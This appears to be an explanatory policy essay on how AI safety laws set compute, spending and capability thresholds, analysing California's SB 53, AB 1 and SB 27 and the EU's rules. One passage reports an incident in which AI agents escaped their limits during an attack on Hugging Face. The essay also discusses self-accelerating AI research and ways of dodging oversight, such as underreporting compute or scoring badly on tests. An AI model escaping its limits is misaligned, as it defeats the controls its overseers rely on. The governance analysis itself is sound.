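Bommasani, Arora and colleagues propose a blueprint that would go further and settle the response in advance. Transformer notes that it resembles if-then commitments, in which a developer promises specific safeguards if a model reaches a specific capability. People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Sarma and colleagues are warier of automatic triggers, because AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and people disputed what each one meant. They would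 rather have a milestone prompt a fresh assessment.

A legislature could combine the two ideas by requiring tests now and keeping a stricter bill drafted, debated and ready for a vote. This would shorten the period in which the danger could arrive before the law. At a 1% chance a year, cutting the response time from two years to six months lowers p from about 2% to 0.5%. That is too low to justify the $1 billion law in the example, but still high enough to justify requiring disclosure and incident reports.

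## Writing legal thresholds that survive a wrong forecast

A legislature has to specify which companies and models its law covers and when their duties begin. Any number it picks rests on a forecast, and the law may stay in force for years after that forecast is out of date. Drafters cannot avoid this, but they can choose a condition that stays useful if progress is faster or slower than they expected, and decide in advance who will correct it.

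### Four conditions a law can use

| Condition | When it applies | How easily an outsider can check it | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Fairly easily, from the number of chips and the length of the run | Train a smaller model with better methods |
| Spending or revenue | Spending before training, revenue often a year or more after | Easily, from audited accounts | Move research to a partner, or raise money without selling anything |
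| Tested capability | During or after training | With difficulty, because testers need access to the model | Test badly, or choose easy tests |
| Observed speed of progress | After months of faster progress | With the most difficulty, because the evidence is in company records | Choose favorable benchmarks, or leave out unreleased models |

A company decides how large a training run will be before it starts, so a regulator can know months ahead that a covered model is coming. But compute measures the effort that went into a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do.

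Revenue is a late signal. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose sales first passed $500 million in 2027 would not take on the heavier duties until January 2028. A developer that had raised $5 billion but sold nothing would not take them on at all. A threshold based on research spending avoids both problems, because a company has to pay for chips and staff before it has a model.

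Some drafters combine several measures of size. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists six, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than 500 AI staff and training with more than 10^26 operations. It has a separate requirement about capabilities. When a law applies only to companies that meet every condition on such a list, a company can escape it by avoiding one. Applying the law to any company that meets at least one condition makes evasion hard, but the law will then cover some companies it wasn't meant to cover, such as a valuable software firm that trains nothing large.

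Tested capability is closer to the harm than the other conditions, but models can improve substantially between tests, so the trigger has to be lower than the level legislators fear. Suppose they fear AI that can complete 160-hour tasks, and developers test every six months. If time horizons double every 131 days, METR's middle estimate, they grow 2.6-fold between tests, so the trigger should be no higher than about 61 hours. If they double every 89 days, the limit falls to about 39 hours. METR's current tasks give reliable measurements only up to 16 hours, so evaluators would need a better test before a law could use either figure.

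Faster progress is the most direct sign that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but it is hard to measure precisely. METR's interval for Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace, so if a legal duty had begun at twice the old pace, it would have been unclear in October whether the duty applied.

Drafters can use these conditions in sequence. Compute or spending can determine which companies must test their models and report the results, since those duties are fairly cheap and covering a company unnecessarily does little harm. The results can then determine which companies take on the expensive duties.

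### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from, and how they age

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had used that many, so the threshold was meant for the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, because a specialized model might be dangerous at a much smaller size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators had already used the 10^26 figure in SB 1047, and they used it again in SB 53.

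European negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 training operations in December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, took about 2 × 10^25, so the European threshold was just low enough to include it. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at either threshold. At first, the two round numbers separated a few large developers from everyone else, but by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25.

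Legislators cannot tell whether an old compute threshold is too high or too low until they decide what the law is meant to cover. A threshold meant to cover only the frontier should rise about fivefold a year, along with the compute of the largest training runs. If the law is meant to cover a particular dangerous ability, the threshold should fall as better methods reduce the compute needed to produce that ability. If both thresholds start at 10^26 operations and methods improve threefold a year, the first law would need a threshold of 2.5 × 10^27 after two years, and the second would need 1.1 × 10^25.

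For a fixed ability, the arithmetic is simple. If methods improve g-fold a year, the compute needed after t years is the original amount divided by g^t. It has therefore fallen tenfold after:

years = ln(10) / ln(g)

| Yearly improvement in methods (g) | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|
| 2-fold, the low end of the range Bengio and colleagues report | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold, their central figure | 2.1 years |
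| 6-fold, the high end | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 1 year |
| 20-fold, the rate implied if AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast | 9 months |

The 20-fold rate depends on METR's disputed assessment of one company. The other rates are averages over many abilities, and some improvements work only in large models, so a small model may gain less than the average.

Spending thresholds become outdated even faster, because chips also get cheaper. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing every year and methods become three times as efficient, an ability that costs $1 billion to develop today will cost $100 million in about 18 months.

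A count of training compute also misses ability that a model gains later. Xavier (2026) argues in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that rules tied only to training scale are therefore likely to be incomplete. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53 does not name. That omission matters because a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, a method called distillation, to give it some of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute.

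Neither law counts the computing a model does when somebody uses it. A model with 405 billion parameters performs about 8 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens of reasoning, which is about one 12-millionth of 10^25. Even if the law counted that computing, users could have the model reason a thousand times longer without bringing it noticeably closer to a threshold. A law can address this by requiring developers to test each model with the most computing they use themselves or offer to customers, and to test it again when they improve its tools.

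### AB 1

California legislators introduced two major bills on December 7, 2026, the first day of their new session. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarizes AB 1 as a tougher version of SB 53, with a threshold of 10^25, evaluators inside the companies and stronger enforcement. The other bill, SB 27, would limit how fast the largest developers can advance.

| | SB 53 (in force) | AB 1 | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
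| Training compute | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 | More than 10^25 |
| Size test for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development | Over $1 billion on it in the past 12 months |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework | Assess catastrophic risk before internal use and release, and accept state-assigned evaluators | Limit the share of compute spent on AI research, and wait before using new models for it |
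| State's strongest power | A fine | An order to suspend a model's training, use or release | Limits on the speed of AI progress |

For a law aimed at a fixed level of danger, AB 1's tenfold cut to the compute threshold would only restore the coverage SB 53 had when Newsom signed it. If AB 1 passed in 2027, it would take effect on the usual date of January 1, 2028, 27 months after he signed SB 53. At a rate of threefold a year, methods would have improved about 12-fold by then.

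SB 53 already shows how a threshold can miss important events. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1, says it is unclear whether developers had to report any of the past year's incidents to the government, including the attack on Hugging Face. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports. In the Hugging Face attack, agents escaped their limits but did not cause the deaths or injuries that most of SB 53's reporting categories require. AB 1 would cover such incidents and shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour if lives are at imminent risk.

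AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, none of which self-improvement causes by itself. Companies that must look for self-improvement get a warning earlier than if they waited for signs of an attack. They would also have to look for it before using a new model internally, which matters because the most capable models are often unreleased.

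A legal threshold based on automated AI research has to specify how much automation counts. Ziosi's definition covers only AI that fully automates AI research. If a law adopts that definition, a company could let AI do 95% of its research and report that it had not reached the threshold. If any AI help with research counts, every leading developer reached the threshold long ago. A drafter could instead set several levels, such as AI doing 50%, 80% and 95% of the work, measured by the time people would need to do it, with stricter duties at each higher level.

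AB 1 depends less on exact numbers than SB 53 does, because an evaluator inside a company can notice a danger that no drafter thought of. The emergency orders reported by Newsweek would let the state respond without waiting for a new law. They would also give the state more discretion, so developers would find it harder to predict what it might order.

### SB 27's cap and waiting period

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, responds to what he called a "race dynamic" that is "eclipsing safety checks", as quoted by White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The AI Futures Project published a detailed reading of it two days after its introduction. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two main limits:

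- **A cap on research computing.** A covered developer could spend no more than a certain percentage of its compute on frontier AI research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.
- **A waiting period.** For some time after a developer last changed a model's weights, it could train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety work, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research.

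The percentage and the length of the waiting period are still blank. The penalty would be up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day, and that revenue percentage is also blank.

How these blanks are filled will largely determine what the bill does. Suppose a developer now spends 60% of its compute on research and the cap is 40%. Its research compute would fall by a third, which would slow software progress by 17% under Greenblatt's formula. Because the cap also covers computing for AI agents, it could reduce the supply of research labor too, and progress would then slow by up to a third. However, research compute can still grow under a fixed percentage cap. If the developer's total compute then grew 2.5-fold a year, its research compute would return to the old level in a little over five months.

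The waiting period slows the feedback loop in which each model helps develop the next. If a model takes three months to develop, a three-month wait before it can help would double the cycle, while a 14-day wait would lengthen it by about 15%. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself, according to the technology writer Michael Parekh in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a speed limit on self-improvement written into law.

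Lifland and colleagues support the bill and think that, on a quite optimistic estimate, it might gain about a year. They want AI development to slow and have advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors. They still find the bill too weak, mainly because both limits apply only to models above 10^25. They think a newly trained model just below that threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that a wait of several months would leave available.

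Whether that is right depends on g, the rate at which methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, a new model trained with just under 10^25 operations would match one trained with 10^26 operations 25 months earlier. If they improve 20-fold a year, the gap shrinks to nine months. Over a six-month wait, even the 20-fold rate offsets only a 4.5-fold difference in operations. The exemption would therefore make a six-month wait ineffective if the older model had used less than about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, if methods improved more than 20-fold a year, or if distillation helped the small model. The claim is plausible but not certain, and the exemption will get easier to exploit every year.

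The bill's measure of computing also has a weakness, because the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Chips can perform roughly twice as many operations a second when they use half as many bits for each number. A developer that gave half its chips to research and half to customers could run the customers' half at the lower precision and report that research took only 33% of its operations. Outsiders might not find out for some time, because independent verification of the monthly reports starts 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then.

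The bill's dates are also close to its supporters' forecasts of the danger:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 4, 2027 | California's legislative session begins in earnest |
| April 1, 2027 | SB 27's cap and waiting period would start |
| May 2027 | Kokotajlo's median date for the superhuman AI researcher |
| July 2027 | The state could start limiting the pace of progress in other ways |
| Later in 2027 | The other authors' median dates |
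| October 1, 2028 | Independent verification of compute reports would start |

If Kokotajlo's forecast is right, there is about an even chance that the superhuman AI researcher will exist by the time the cap has been in force for a month or two. That timing assumes the legislature can finish in 87 days, but SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature. California laws normally take effect the following January, so an April start would need an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. A January 2028 start would come after every author's median forecast.

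### Objections to the thresholds

The venture capitalist David Sacks objected in October to a federal draft that also used a threshold of 10^25 operations. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Falling computing prices support his prediction. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second needs about seven million hours to reach 10^25, which costs $14 million at $2 an hour. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, the same run will cost less than $3 million in four years.

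Sacks's objection applies less to the California bills than to any law that relies on compute alone. AB 1 reserves its strongest requirements for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, and SB 27 sets its spending threshold at $1 billion. Startups would still have AB 1's basic duties once they trained a model above the compute threshold.

Employees at OpenAI, which SB 27 would cover, also disagree about the bill. Mowshowitz reports that one supports both SB 27 and AB 1, while another likes AB 1 but worries about SB 27's fractional cap. There are good reasons to worry about such a cap. Under a 40% cap, a company with a million chips could use 400,000 for research, while one with 100,000 could use only 40,000, even if the smaller company were more careful. A developer could also raise its research limit by adding compute to serve more customers at a loss.

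A more basic objection, from people who want rules only for demonstrated harms, is that SB 27 would restrict research that has injured nobody. Mowshowitz partly accepts the concern. A year ago he would not have endorsed such a bill, because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now endorses one because he thinks recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. If that has not happened by the start of 2028, anyone who shares his reasoning should want the state to loosen the limits, so the law needs a way to do that.

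### Revision, test triggers and expiry dates

SB 53 is hard to revise. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), but the legislature must pass a bill to change them. SB 1047 would have been quicker to revise. It would have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model itself from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, and it can also apply the same rules to a model below it, for example after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

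The more often an agency resets a threshold, the less it drifts from the fixed ability it is meant to capture. If methods improve threefold in a year, a threshold reset annually is up to three times too high by the end of the year, while one reset quarterly is never more than 1.3 times too high. If methods improve 20-fold, the largest errors are 20 times and 2.1 times. SB 27 would have California's emergency services office adjust the bill's caps quarterly, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

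An agency with this much power can also make mistakes or give in to the companies it regulates. SB 27 would require the office to make findings and consider less burdensome options before imposing a limit, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Legislators could add a range, letting the office set a waiting period of 14 to 120 days but requiring a new law to go beyond that.

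Duties that begin when a model passes a test need no date, because they start whenever the capability arrives, if it ever does. Xavier, who writes mainly about governments' own use of AI, recommends triggers of this kind that take effect automatically when certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appear. Because the test largely determines when the duties apply, a law should say who runs it, how hard they must try to get the model to succeed, and what happens if the test becomes saturated. A sensible rule is that a developer whose model scores near the maximum must assume the model has the capability until a harder test shows otherwise.

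An expiry date limits how long a law stays in force if legislators expected a danger too soon. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that lawmakers proposed a "temporary moratorium" on self-improving AI, which would need a second vote to continue. But legislatures can renew a law out of habit, as Congress repeatedly did with expiring parts of the 2001 Patriot Act. They can also let a law lapse just before they need it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's three forecasters estimated when the automated coder would arrive, and two of their ranges ran to 2050 or later. On either of those views, a law that ended in 2030 could end too soon. Drafters can reduce that risk by letting expensive limits expire while reporting duties continue, so that legislators have recent evidence when they vote on renewal.

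The European Union takes another approach in the safety chapter of its 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the code divide each serious risk into tiers and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and draw on surveys and joint forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

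These forecasts come from people who can see unreleased models, and they give regulators a record to check later. If five companies each gave a 20% chance of reaching the next tier within a year and four reached it, regulators would have good reason to treat the next round of estimates as too low. However, the code is voluntary, Meta refused to sign it, and companies need not publish their full frameworks. A company also has an incentive to give a late date if an early one would bring more scrutiny. A legislature could require these forecasts by law, make them public after a delay, and require companies to explain large errors.

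### Developers' own thresholds

Companies have written their own capability thresholds for years, but they use different measures even for the same danger:

| Developer | Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
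| Google DeepMind (2025) | Lower level: AI has substantially accelerated progress above historical rates. Higher level: AI can fully automate a research team's work |

If the pace of progress doubled at all three companies, Anthropic would reach its threshold, OpenAI would be well short of its threshold of a fivefold speedup, and Google DeepMind would have to decide what "substantially" means in its own. SB 53 enforces each company's own framework, so it holds competitors to different standards.

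Companies can also weaken their commitments. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, it also allowed itself to reduce its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. SB 53 requires only a public justification for such changes, so a company can avoid a penalty for breaking a commitment by withdrawing it first.

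One advantage of letting companies set the thresholds is that they can revise a bad one in weeks. A law could keep most of that flexibility by letting companies tighten a threshold immediately but making them wait 90 days before loosening one, so that a regulator has time to object. It could also set a minimum that applies to all companies.

### A checklist applied to SB 27's waiting period

The waiting period shows what a drafter can check before a clause goes to a vote:

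1. **What does the number stand for?** The 10^25 line stands for models useful enough to speed up AI research. That is a fixed ability, so the threshold should fall over time.
2. **What is the cheapest way around it?** A developer could do its research with a newer, smaller model, or let a startup use the large one and buy the results.
3. **Can somebody check it on the first day?** The independent checks planned for October 2028 would come too late, and would cover compute reports instead of what each model had done.
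4. **Who can correct it, and how far?** The state office needs a range within which it can change the wait without a new law.
5. **What happens if the forecast is wrong?** Xavier suggests that rules should remain usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates.
6. **When does it end?** The clause should lapse unless legislators vote to keep it.

A revised clause could read as follows, with invented figures:

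> A very large frontier developer may not use a model to automate frontier AI research, or pay others to do so, for 60 days after a material change to the model's weights if (a) the developer used more than 10^25 operations to train the model, or (b) the model scores higher on the state's tests of AI research than every model the developer may already use for that purpose. After publishing its findings, the Office may change the 60-day period to any length from 14 to 120 days. Evaluators may inspect usage records from the first day. This section expires on January 1, 2030, unless the legislature renews it.

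Part (b) closes the gap for small models, but a small model would trigger the wait only if it beats what the developer already has. The definition of a "very large frontier developer" needs a matching change, because it currently counts only spending on models above 10^25.

If progress slows, the office can cut the wait to 14 days, and the clause will expire if nobody makes a case for it. If progress continues at its present rate, the 60 days give evaluators time to test each new model before it helps build the next. If progress accelerates, the office can double the wait within weeks, and part (b) covers small models as they overtake large ones. The tests in part (b) would then be the weakest point, because a developer could avoid the wait if its new model scored badly.
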